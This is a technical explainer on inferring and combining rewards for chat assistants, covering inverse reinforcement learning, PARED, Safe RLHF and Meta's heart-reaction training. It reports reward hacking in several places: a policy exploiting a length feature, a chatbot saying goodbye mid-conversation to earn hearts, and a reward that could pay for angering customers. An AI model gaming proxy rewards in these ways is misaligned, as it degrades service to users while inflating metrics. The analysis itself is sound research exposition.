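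A closely related method trains a *discriminator*, a classifier that estimates the probability $D$ that a reply came from the expert rather than the policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* defines the reward as $\log D - \log(1-D)$. The table shows what an ideal discriminator would learn as the policy improves.

| How often the policy asks | $D$ for asking | $D$ for guessing | Reward for asking, minus reward for guessing |
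| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.33 | 1.10 |
| 65% | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The first discriminator recovers the weight of 1.10. Once the policy matches the agents, the discriminator can't tell the two apart and the reward disappears. A discriminator that developers keep retraining therefore measures what the policy still gets wrong, and its final version would be useless for training a new assistant from scratch.

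### Rewards that explain the same behaviour

In multi-turn conversations, even more rewards fit the same behaviour, because credit can move between turns. Suppose an agent can open the order screen, which always shows the right order, and then either answer or hand the customer to a colleague.

| Action | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open the order screen | 0 | 1 |
| Answer correctly from the screen | 1 | 0 |
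| Hand over after opening the screen | 0 | −1 |
| Hand over without opening the screen | 0 | 0 |

Every complete conversation has the same total under both rewards, so no number of transcripts can show which one the agents have in mind. Suppose the shop then installs a new order system that sometimes shows the wrong order. Reward 1 still depends on a correct answer, but an assistant trained on reward 2 would earn its point just by opening the screen and lose it by handing the customer over, which may now be the right thing to do.

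*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) describes exactly which rewards produce the same behaviour under the maximum-entropy model. It also proves that demonstrations from sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant. The shop could apply this by recording its agents using both order systems, provided the agents want the same things in both.

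Skalse and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, compared what each kind of data can reveal about a reward with what each use of the reward requires. Uncertainty about the reward does no harm if every reward that fits the data leads to the same decision. For example, adding the same number to the reward for every reply to a message doesn't change which reply is best. But the assistant's reply also influences what the customer writes next. If a reward inferred from single replies adds 5 points to every reply to an angry message, an assistant trained with it on whole conversations could get more reward by making customers angry.

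The scale of the reward doesn't matter if the shop also trains its assistant with the $\beta$ it assumed for the agents. A weight of 0.55 with a $\beta$ of 0.5 gives the same policy as a weight of 1.10 with a $\beta$ of 1. The scale does matter if the shop combines the inferred reward with another term. For example, if the shop values the customer's extra wait at −0.8, asking is worthwhile with a weight of 1.10 but not with 0.55.

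A more serious problem is that $\beta$ allows only for random inconsistency, and people also make systematic mistakes. A weight of +1.10 fits the transcripts if agents usually choose the better reply, but −1.10 fits them equally well if agents usually choose the worse one, perhaps because a manager once told them to ask. The positive weight would train the assistant to ask, and the negative weight would train it to guess.

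Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone isn't enough to distinguish what people want from the mistakes they make. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve this, and neither does watching people in more environments. Someone has to assume how people err, and the demonstrations can't confirm that assumption. It is reasonable to assume that the shop's agents usually choose the better reply, though this is less safe for a tired agent at the end of a shift.

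Even if the agents make no mistakes, IRL recovers their reward, not the customers'. If the shop pays a bonus for short conversations, agents will guess more often, and IRL will infer that asking has little value. And if three-quarters of the agents always ask and the rest never do, the average weight of 1.10 describes none of them. An assistant that serves a new group of customers may need a different weight, which the old transcripts won't show.

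### Booking systems

Researchers tried IRL on task-oriented dialogue before large chat models existed. *Why Guided Dialog Policy Learning performs well?* (2023) points out that the usual hand-written reward, with a bonus for success and a small penalty per turn, encourages short conversations even where a longer one would be appropriate. It also slows down learning, because the system gets no signal about which turns were good.

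Kwan and colleagues credit Boularias and colleagues with the first use of IRL for this problem, in 2010. In a Wizard-of-Oz experiment, a person secretly played the part of the system, and IRL inferred weights on a set of features from that person's choices. Later researchers switched to adversarial methods because the original form of IRL required too much computation for more complex tasks.

In *Guided Dialog Policy Learning*, Takanobu, Zhu and Huang (2019) applied adversarial IRL to conversations that cover several services. Their reward estimator scores each action the system takes, given the state of the conversation, so the policy gets feedback at every turn. It also infers the customer's goal, which developers had to specify in advance for earlier rewards. Takanobu et al. report much higher task success than the best earlier methods on a multi-service dialogue dataset.

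The adversarial training may not have been essential to this result. *Why Guided Dialog Policy Learning performs well?* analyses its effects and proposes a way to estimate the reward without it. Kwan and colleagues note that researchers usually tested such systems with simulated users instead of people, which is a weakness in the field's evaluations.

### Does IRL beat plain imitation?

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same demonstrations and is much simpler. In the clarifying-question example, it would also produce an assistant that asks 75% of the time. As Zeng and colleagues point out, both methods maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations, and IRL adds only the condition that the policy must be optimal for some reward. If the reward model could represent any reward, this condition would rule out almost nothing, because the reward $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ makes any policy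 $\pi$ optimal as long as the reference policy can give the same replies. Any advantage of IRL must therefore come from elsewhere, perhaps from the reward model capturing a pattern that carries over to new messages, or from the policy practising on its own replies.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* describes another difference between supervised fine-tuning and one adversarial method. Supervised fine-tuning minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^E, \pi)$, which is large if the policy rarely gives replies that the expert often gives. The adversarial method minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi^E)$, which is large if the policy often gives replies that the expert rarely gives. Both objectives favour the same policy if the model can copy the expert exactly, but a small model may not be able to.

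Suppose half of the agents write formally, half write chattily, and only 1% of their replies are muddled. A small model can implement only one of the two policies in the table.

| Policy | Formal | Chatty | Muddled | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^E, \pi)$ | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi^E)$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% | 40% | **0.46** | 1.18 |
| Formal | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | **0.63** |

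Supervised fine-tuning would select the mixed policy, and the adversarial method would select the formal one. Customers would probably prefer the formal policy, since a muddled reply is worse than a stiff one. But its replies would be less varied, because the chatty style would almost disappear.

Zeng and colleagues also argue that errors compound in imitation and that IRL handles unfamiliar situations better, because the policy has a goal to pursue. But they cite a result by Foster and colleagues that imitation need not get worse in longer tasks. Zeng and colleagues add that this guarantee requires minimising the training loss exactly, which isn't possible for neural networks, and that they know of no study of how much the remaining error matters. They also consider text generation simpler than most problems in this literature, because each new word extends the text in a predictable way.

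Their experiment started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model after supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat, a large set of machine-generated conversations. They treated the UltraChat replies as better than the model's own and ran the alternating algorithm. They compared this with SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), which trains the policy directly on the same kind of pairs without a separate reward model. The table shows scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, which has 80 questions with follow-ups.

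| Model | First turn | Second turn | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.66 | 5.09 | 5.37 |
| SPIN, one round | 6.75 | 5.56 | 6.16 |
| SPIN, two rounds | 3.18 | 3.41 | 3.29 |
| IRL, one round | 6.71 | 5.96 | 6.33 |
| IRL, two rounds | 7.01 | 6.19 | 6.60 |

IRL improved the average by 0.96 points in one round, but SPIN gained 0.79 without a reward model, so most of the first round's improvement seems to come from contrasting demonstrations with the model's own replies. SPIN then collapsed in the second round while IRL kept improving, which could reflect an advantage of the reward model or badly chosen settings for SPIN. The starting model also had less training than the others, so a fairer test of supervised fine-tuning would have given it the same extra computation.

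Demonstrations can also supplement paid comparisons. Zeng and colleagues trained one reward model on comparisons alone and another on comparisons plus demonstrations. Adding demonstrations raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 71.2% to 72.6%. Accuracy on reasoning questions rose from 69.2% to 76.8%, but accuracy on difficult chat questions fell from 56.6% to 55.4%.

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating language via scalable inverse reinforcement learning*, tested IRL as an alternative to supervised fine-tuning on fixed sets of demonstrations. According to Zeng and colleagues, the method improved task performance while keeping the replies varied, and could do this without generating new replies during training. The formal policy in the earlier example lost variety, but this result suggests that the loss isn't inevitable. Wulfmeier also co-wrote the survey, so its summary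 is not an independent assessment.

### A reward made of eight features

A reward model with billions of parameters is hard to inspect. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, instead inferred a reward from eight features of each reply, a method they call PARED. The features include the reply's length, its mix of topics, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from the language model Gemma 3 27B.

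The developers train a logistic discriminator to distinguish demonstrations from the policy's replies using only the eight features, their squares and their pairwise products, 44 terms in all. The reward is $\log D$. They then train the policy on this reward with a KL penalty, while repeatedly refitting the discriminator to the policy's recent replies.

This restriction helps with a problem that affects all discriminators. If the shop's agents make typos and the assistant doesn't, an unrestricted discriminator can recognise the agents by their typos, and the assistant will learn to make them. Sun and van der Schaar's earlier *Inverse-RLignment* (2024) deals with this by comparing the fine-tuned model's replies with the original model's, so both sets are machine-written.

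GPT-5.1 wrote the main set of 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children. Wiliński and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model. Gemini 2.5 Flash then compared the trained model's replies with those of the untrained model. The table leaves out ties.

| Training | Wins with 4,000 demonstrations | Wins with 500 demonstrations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.0% | 57.9% |
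| PARED only | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |

PARED alone did better than supervised fine-tuning when demonstrations were scarce, but worse when there were more. Applied after supervised fine-tuning, it added 6.8 points with 4,000 demonstrations and 7.6 with 500, without anyone writing more replies. But increasing the number of demonstrations from 500 to 4,000 raised supervised fine-tuning's score by 21.1 points. A team that can collect more demonstrations would probably gain more from them than from IRL.

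Direct preference optimisation achieved some of PARED's gain without an explicit reward. Applied after supervised fine-tuning, with demonstrations as the better replies and the model's own as the worse ones, it reached 82.0%, compared with PARED's 85.8%, and the confidence intervals overlap.

To test whether the inferred weights were useful, Wiliński and colleagues also trained on a plain average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. For Qwen after supervised fine-tuning, the plain average reached only 73.8%, clearly worse than learning the weights from the demonstrations. Without supervised fine-tuning, it did as well as PARED (72.4% and 72.1%). For Gemma 3 4B after supervised fine-tuning, it did much better than PARED (75.9% and 61.8%).

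They also tried using the reward to choose replies instead of training on it. For each prompt, they generated 16 replies with a different model, gpt-oss-20b, and the highest-scoring one beat a random one 58.2% of the time. The discriminator could distinguish demonstrations from that model's replies fairly well, but ranking 16 similar replies from one model is harder.

### How length became a loophole

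Because the features have names, the researchers could see how the reward failed. In one experiment, they fitted the discriminator once and did not update it again. The average reply grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, nearly three times the demonstrations' average of 532. The final policy won 58.1% of comparisons, compared with 79.0% for supervised fine-tuning alone.

The discriminator's weights explain the growth. For adults, it added 2.57 times the length and 2.75 times the squared length, with length in units of 2,048 tokens. Going from 574 to 1,480 tokens therefore raised the log-odds that a reply came from the expert by

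$$
2.57 \times (0.723 - 0.280) + 2.75 \times (0.723^2 - 0.280^2) \approx 2.36
$$

This multiplies the odds by about 10.6, ignoring the products of length with other features. By the end of training, a randomly chosen expert demonstration received a higher reward than a randomly chosen reply from the policy only 7.6% of the time.

Refitting the discriminator during training mostly removed this loophole. Replies stayed at about 648 tokens, and the win rate was 85.8%. Leaving length out of the features also worked. The policy then won 83.7% of comparisons when the discriminator was fixed and 84.6% when it was refitted.

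PARED also reached 84.6% without supervised fine-tuning when length was left out of its features, compared with 72.1% when length was included. This comparison is only rough, because Wiliński and colleagues designed the test to compare fixed and refitted discriminators, but removing that one feature apparently took PARED from performing worse than supervised fine-tuning to performing better. The developers' choice of features is a form of supervision too. Removing length added 12.5 points in this test, almost as much as the 13.7 points from starting with supervised fine-tuning.

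In a further test with 4,000 UltraFeedback prompts and demonstrations from DeepSeek-V3.2, PARED alone won 71.7% of comparisons and supervised fine-tuning won 56.1%. Results across models and datasets show that PARED can improve on supervised fine-tuning, but the best way to start it and the size of the benefit vary. A single language model judged all of these results, and it may favour certain styles.

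### What people have to supply

IRL needs at least as many kinds of supervision as a warm start from demonstrations.

| What IRL needs | Who supplies it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstrations | Experts, or a stronger model | 500 or 4,000 replies from GPT-5.1 for PARED |
| A model of how experts err | Developers, by assumption | The value of $\beta$ and the reference policy |
| Features, or a type of reward model | Developers, with some way to measure each feature | Eight features for PARED, two of them scored by Gemma 3 27B |
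| Replies from the current policy | The model itself, but conversations also need a partner | New replies after each update |

Kreutzer and colleagues' objection is therefore correct for IRL. IRL doesn't reduce the number of demonstrations needed, and the assumptions in the second row require judgement that can't be obtained from logs. But a team that has already collected demonstrations for a warm start can reuse them for IRL, as PARED did, at little cost beyond computing.

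Sampling from the assistant's policy is easy only for single replies. To sample a whole conversation, the shop needs someone to answer the assistant, so it must either expose real customers to an unfinished system or build simulated customers. Kwan and colleagues note that a reliable simulator often requires a lot of expert knowledge or labelled data. The method of Wulfmeier and colleagues avoids this sampling by working from a fixed dataset.

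The helpfulness and harmlessness scores are a less visible source of supervision. PARED required no new human comparisons, but it relied on Gemma 3 27B's standard of helpfulness.

### Real users as the experts

Takanobu and colleagues used a dialogue dataset, Zeng and colleagues used machine-generated conversations, and the PARED demonstrations came from prompted models. None of the experiments described here inferred a reward from people using a deployed product. Researchers had prepared or selected the examples in advance, so the results don't show how well IRL would work on the hurried and inconsistent behaviour in a real log.

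The answer is different under a broader definition of IRL. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* defines IRL to include any method that infers an objective from human feedback, including RLHF and direct preference optimisation. By that definition, Meta's heart-predicting reward model was already IRL on a deployed system. But a heart is a rating, and Kreutzer and colleagues asked about recovering the reward from demonstrations.

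A coding assistant is probably the easiest place to try this. *Echo* already records the assistant's suggestions and the programmer's final code. Step 2 of the alternating algorithm needs these pairs, although Dong and colleagues used the programmers' code only for supervised fine-tuning. A reward inferred from the pairs could rank several suggestions before the programmer sees one. The developers would have to make sure that the reward measured code quality and not programmers' habits of spacing and naming, which also distinguish their code from the assistant's.

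The shop's customers reveal what they want through their choices, even though they don't write replies. Suppose 75% of customers choose to wait ten minutes for a human agent instead of continuing with the assistant at once. Under the same assumptions as before, a human agent is worth 1.10 more to them than the assistant, plus whatever they lose by waiting. This inference works only if customers know how long the wait is and how good the assistant is, and many would judge the assistant by the last chatbot they used.

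The shop could then infer one reward from its agents and another from its customers. Even if both weights were 1.10, they wouldn't be equally important, because each depends on how consistent the shop assumed that group to be.

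## How are several objectives combined in one training run?

The shop could reward its assistant for customers' approval, for imitating its best agents and for following the refund rules. All three rewards change the same parameters, so the developers have to decide how much each one influences a training step. They can add the rewards together, raise one while holding another above a minimum, or train on each reward with a separate set of prompts.

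### Adding the rewards together

With $r_j$ for the rewards and $w_j$ for their weights, the developers maximise

$$
\sum_j w_j\,\mathbb{E}\big[r_j(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})
$$

Developers choose a weight for each score, but a score's influence on the total also depends on its scale. Suppose the weights are 0.7 for a helpfulness score and 0.3 for the predicted chance of a heart. If one reply is ahead by 0.3 on helpfulness and another is ahead by one percentage point on the chance of a heart, the first lead adds 0.21 to the total and the second adds 0.003. The helpfulness lead counts seventy times as much, although its weight is only about twice as large. Developers can rescale the scores to have the same spread, but the balance then depends on the replies they used to measure the spread.

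Even with sensible scales, a weight's effect is hard to predict. Suppose a customer asks for a refund that the rules don't allow. The assistant can promise it anyway, which 90% of customers approve of, or explain the rules, which 60% approve of. The second reward is 1 for following the rules and 0 for breaking them, and has weight $w$. If the original assistant gave both replies equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, the trained assistant follows the rules 27% of the time with $w = 0.2$, 73% with $w = 0.4$ and 95% with $w = 0.6$. Few shop owners could say which of these weights they want, but most could say how often the assistant may break the rules.

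### Setting a minimum

The owner can state that requirement directly by setting a floor, $c$, for one reward while training raises the other:

$$
\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r_1] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[r_2] \ge c
$$

The usual way to solve this is to add the second reward with a weight $\lambda$, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, and to adjust the weight during training:

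$$
\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(c - \mathbb{E}[r_2])\big)
$$

The step size is $\eta$. If the assistant breaks the rules too often, $\lambda$ rises and the next updates put more emphasis on the rules. If it does better than the floor requires, $\lambda$ falls. The table shows the refund example with a floor of 90% and a step size of 0.5, assuming the assistant adapts fully to each new weight.

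| Adjustment | Weight on the rules ($\lambda$) | Keeps to the rules | Customers who approve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0 | 5% | 89% |
| 1 | 0.43 | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.49 | 87% | 64% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 88% | 63% |
| Eventually | 0.52 | 90% | 63% |

Fixing the weight at 0.52 from the start would have produced the same assistant. With a KL penalty and a sufficiently flexible model, any achievable floor on an average corresponds to some fixed weight, so using a floor doesn't make better assistants possible. Its advantage is that the owner can choose an outcome and let the training procedure find the weight.

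An assistant can meet a floor on its average compliance even if its failures are concentrated in one kind of case. For example, it might follow the rules for every small refund and break them for most of the large ones. The method also gives no credit for exceeding the floor, so a 90% floor is appropriate only if the owner considers 90% good enough.

### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, applied this method to language models. They asked crowdworkers to rank the same replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The crowdworkers also marked each reply as safe or unsafe after considering 14 kinds of harm. One model learned a helpfulness reward and another learned a cost, $C$, which is higher for more harmful replies.

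Dai and colleagues needed the safe-or-unsafe marks because the Bradley–Terry loss only determines differences between scores, so it can't tell developers where to put a limit. They therefore added two terms to the loss:

$$
\mathcal{L}_C = -\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_w)-C(x,y_l)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_w\,C(x,y_w)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(x,y_l)\big)
$$

Here $y_w$ is the more harmful reply of the pair, $y_l$ is the less harmful one, and $s$ is +1 for a reply marked unsafe and −1 for one marked safe. The first term is the usual ranking loss. The other two push the costs of unsafe replies above zero and the costs of safe replies below it, so zero marks the boundary between safe and unsafe.

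Ideally, every reply would have a cost below zero. Dai and colleagues considered this too difficult to guarantee and limited the average instead, with an adjustable margin $d$:

$$
\mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] + d \le 0
$$

With $d$ at zero, one very safe reply with a cost of −6 can offset three unsafe ones with a cost of +2 each. The developers still choose the limit, which *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes as a predefined safety threshold. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) objects that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model will meet the limit, and replaces the condition on average cost with one that must hold with high probability.

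Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, in three rounds. The share of its replies that crowdworkers marked as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges found the final model more helpful than the original. The constraint accounts for only part of this improvement, because each round also used new labels, and from the second round researchers attacked the model to find prompts it handled badly.

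A comparison with fixed weights shows the effect of the constraint more clearly. Dai and colleagues tried seven weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one objective but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced, but still did worse than the adjustable multiplier when GPT-4 judged the results. In theory, some fixed weight should match the constraint, so the best one may lie between those they tried. Or a changing weight may help in real training, where the model, unlike the toy assistant, never fully adapts to each weight.

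Separating the questions also made the labels more consistent. Crowdworkers agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.5% of safety comparisons, but on only 61.7% when they had to give one overall preference. To choose between a helpful but dangerous answer and a safe refusal, they have to decide on the spot how to weigh helpfulness against safety, and different people will weigh them differently.

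The method takes a lot of memory and computing, however, because developers have to train a reward model, a cost model and the chat model, as *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) avoids retraining the chat model by applying the trade-off while the model generates text. Both approaches still need labels, and in Safe RLHF paid crowdworkers supplied all of them.

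### Separate prompts for each reward

A reward model trained on dangerous requests may give meaningless scores to birthday poems. Developers can therefore use each reward only on the kind of prompt it was made for. With $\rho_k$ for the prompts that belong to reward $k$, the objective becomes

$$
\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho_k,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_k(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})
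$$

This is still a weighted sum, but only one reward model scores each reply. If developers draw training batches in proportion to the size of each prompt set, the sizes can act as further, less visible weights. The method can also miss a fault when it appears in a set whose reward model doesn't check for it. If the shop scores refund questions for accuracy and small talk for hearts, no reward discourages the assistant from making a false promise during small talk.

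### Meta's heart reactions

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han and colleagues combined separate prompt sets with explicit weights. They wanted a user signal that was common enough to learn from, easy to interpret and related to long-term satisfaction, and they chose the heart, which Meta calls a "Love" reaction. To test the link to satisfaction, they checked whether new users of Meta's chatbot were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. A rate of Love reactions 10 percentage points higher on the first day went with 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. The analysis controlled for first-day usage, but people who enjoy chatbots may both give more hearts and stay longer, whatever the replies are like.

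Because only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart, Han and colleagues raised the share with hearts to 10% in their training set of one million examples. Each example contained a reply, the user's message and up to ten turns of earlier conversation. Their reward model, based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, scored a reply with a heart higher than one without in 85% of random pairs. It hardly favoured longer replies, but it was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

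The lack of paired replies was only a small disadvantage. In a side experiment on a public preference dataset, Han and colleagues kept one reply from each pair and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these single replies ranked pairs about 3% less accurately than one trained on the original comparisons.

Han and colleagues also tested whether the model could forecast how a new release would change the rate at which users give hearts. For ten earlier versions of the chatbot, they averaged the predicted chance of a heart over replies to 10,000 fixed prompts. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes that Meta had measured in live tests. They conclude that developers can use the forecast, together with checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety, to block bad releases. However, nobody had trained those ten versions to raise the predicted score, so the correlation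 doesn't show that the forecast will remain accurate for a version trained to maximise it.

The main experiment involved training three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. For each prompt, the model wrote four replies and learned from the one that the reward model for that prompt set scored highest. This choice depends on the order of the scores and not on their size, so the weights probably determined how much training went to each objective more than how much a gain in one score could offset a loss in another.

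Meta then ran an A/B test, assigning users at random to one of the three versions. Each version answered at least one million prompts.

| Measure | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hearts per 100,000 messages | about 100 | about 110 | about 128 |
| Average predicted chance of a heart | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
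| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the lower weight (95% confidence interval about 1% to 19%) and by 28% with the higher one (about 19% to 37%). The larger gain is about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The confidence intervals are calculated as if every message were independent, but Meta assigned whole users to versions, and one enthusiastic user can give many hearts. So the true margins of error are probably wider, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

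Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%, which are drops of 0.07 and 0.25 in the helpfulness model's score. The percentages are hard to interpret because the model uses the Bradley–Terry loss, which makes the zero point of its scores arbitrary. If every score were 10 points higher, the same 0.25 drop would be about 2%. Predicted preferences are clearer. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that annotators will prefer the higher-scoring of two replies about 56% of the time if the scores differ by 0.25, and 52% of the time if they differ by 0.07. The drop in helpfulness at the higher weight is noticeable but not drastic.

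Whether it was worth it depends on what the extra hearts represent. They may reflect a much larger group of pleased users, most of whom don't react, but the paper reports no live results for retention. Han and colleagues' own figures suggest that any effect on retention would be tiny. If their heart rate for new users covers all messages, a gain of 28 hearts per 100,000 messages would mean an increase of only about 0.02% in the odds of staying, even if hearts were a perfect guide.

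The trained versions sounded more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role play, relationship support and casual chat, so a shop that mainly answers refund questions would probably benefit less.

### Why the chatbot said goodbye

Users often gave a heart to close a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as an average message to receive one. The farewells hadn't made these conversations go well, but the reward model learned to associate farewells with hearts, and the chatbot then learned to say goodbye in conversations that weren't ending.

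Even with the lower weight, the chatbot answered one user's greeting by wishing them a wonderful day, as if the conversation were over. With the higher weight, it sometimes said goodbye at every turn, as it did with one user who repeatedly typed gibberish. These farewells were most common when the user's message gave no clear instruction. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

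Farewells probably explain little of the overall gain, though. The number of replies containing "bye" rose by 2,080 per 100,000. If these replies earned hearts at twice the usual rate, they would account for about 2 of the 28 extra hearts. Other ways of closing a conversation may add a few more, but most of the increase must come from something else, such as the warmer tone. If the developers removed the farewells, they would still have to decide whether they want that tone.

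Han and colleagues limited the problem by trying several weights and consider the version with a weight of 0.1 a healthy balance. For future work, they suggest a constraint in place of the sum, so that a predicted heart counts only if the reply is also helpful. One way to write this is

$$
r(x,y) = \begin{cases} r_{\text{heart}}(x,y) & \text{if } r_{\text{help}}(x,y) \ge c \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
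$$

When the rewards are summed, a large enough gain in predicted heart reactions can offset any loss of helpfulness. Separate prompt sets make this easier, because the helpfulness model may never have scored the replies to greetings and gibberish. Under the constraint, a farewell would earn no reward unless the helpfulness model scored it highly enough, as it should when the user is actually leaving. The constraint also applies to every reply, whereas Safe RLHF limits only the average.

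Choosing $c$ would be difficult because the helpfulness scores have no fixed zero. *CharacterFlywheel*, which used the same type of preference model, found that longer conversations systematically received lower scores. A single threshold could therefore rule out good replies late in a conversation and admit poor ones early in one. The developers could instead require each reply to score at least as high as the original model's reply to the same message, which cancels the arbitrary constant in the scores. Han and colleagues did not test any form of the constraint. If the constraint works, expert annotators' judgments will determine when users' approval counts, because the helpfulness model was trained on their comparisons.

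### Engagement, sales and other separate results

*CharacterFlywheel* divides its objectives among stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning uses a mixture of conversations, safety examples and general-purpose data. A short round of direct preference optimisation fixes urgent safety and style problems. Reinforcement learning then focuses on engagement, with annotators' preferences as the main reward. This avoids combining all the objectives in one large sum, but the developers still have to tune the proportions of the data mixture, and a later stage can undo some of an earlier stage's gains.

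Meta reported two measures of engagement from live tests of these models. *Breadth* is the average share of periods in the test week in which a user was active. *Depth* is the average amount of engagement among active users. Version 11 raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%, while version 14 raised them by 8.8% and 11.2%. Each version was compared with its predecessor, so we can't rank the two versions directly from these figures, but they show that breadth and depth can change by quite different amounts.

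Depth can be misleading on its own because it leaves out people who stop using the product. Suppose 50 casual users send 2 messages each and 50 regular users send 20, for an average depth of 11. If a new version drives away half of the casual users, depth rises by 27% to 14, although nobody has sent an extra message. The fall in breadth would reveal the loss of users.

The researchers also tracked abilities that were not their main targets. Version 7, the last before the public launch, scored 50.5% on MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model it was built on. On MBPP, a programming test, it scored 66.6% compared with 86.0%. Meanwhile, the share of replies that violated a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. This may be a good trade-off for a product that lets people chat with invented characters, but it would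 make a coding assistant worse.

Recommendation systems have similar trade-offs. *MetaStrategy* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to help rank items for hundreds of millions of people a day. In a seven-day A/B test in July 2026, clicks rose by 2.11% and the value of transactions by 2.83%. The number of transactions fell by 0.24%, which was not statistically significant. People apparently spent more per purchase instead of buying more often. This difference matters to an operator who wants more customers and not just larger orders, and the value of sales alone would not show it.

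### When users disagree

So far, each objective has been a different quality of a reply. Users who want different things also create several objectives, even if they all judge the same quality. Suppose a parcel has gone missing and the shop's assistant can offer a replacement (A), a refund (B) or a voucher (C). Customers fall into three groups.

| Share of customers | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
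| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | Replacement | Refund | Voucher |
| 30% | Refund | Voucher | Replacement |
| 10% | Voucher | Refund | Replacement |

Customers prefer a replacement to a refund by 60% to 40%, and prefer it to a voucher by the same margin. They prefer a refund to a voucher by 90% to 10%. If the developers collect equal numbers of all three comparisons and train one Bradley–Terry reward model on them, the best-fitting scores are about 1.03 for the replacement, 1.17 for the refund and 0 for the voucher. Reinforcement learning on these scores would favour refunds, even though most customers prefer a replacement to a refund.

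The percentages come from a proof in *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) that a reward model trained this way ranks options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that averages how often an option wins against each of the others. The replacement wins 60% of its comparisons on average, and the refund wins 65% because it does so well against the voucher. Without the voucher, the replacement would have come first. An option that developers include can therefore decide the result even when hardly anyone wants it.

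Customers can also manipulate the result. If everyone who prefers a replacement claimed to like vouchers more than refunds, the refund's average would drop to 35% and the replacement would win.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most users would prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to leave it out. This saves the majority a few seconds, but some poorer students never learn how they could afford college. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. Ratings on a common numerical scale could make this possible if people used the scale in the same way. Hearts don't record strength of preference either, since a heart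 for an amusing reply counts as much as one for life-changing advice. The researchers note that if strong preferences were given more weight, a small group with extreme preferences could determine the outcome.

Their proposal is a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each reply. In one version, the model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and predicts choices with

$$
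P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)
$$

A large $s$ indicates that people disagree about a reply for reasons missing from the model's input. Developers can then examine such replies, or penalise them by using a low percentile of the score distribution as the reward. Suppose a harmful answer has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, because some annotators judged its usefulness and others its danger. A refusal has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The harmful answer has the higher mean, but the refusal has the higher 1st percentile, at about −1.2 compared with −3.7.

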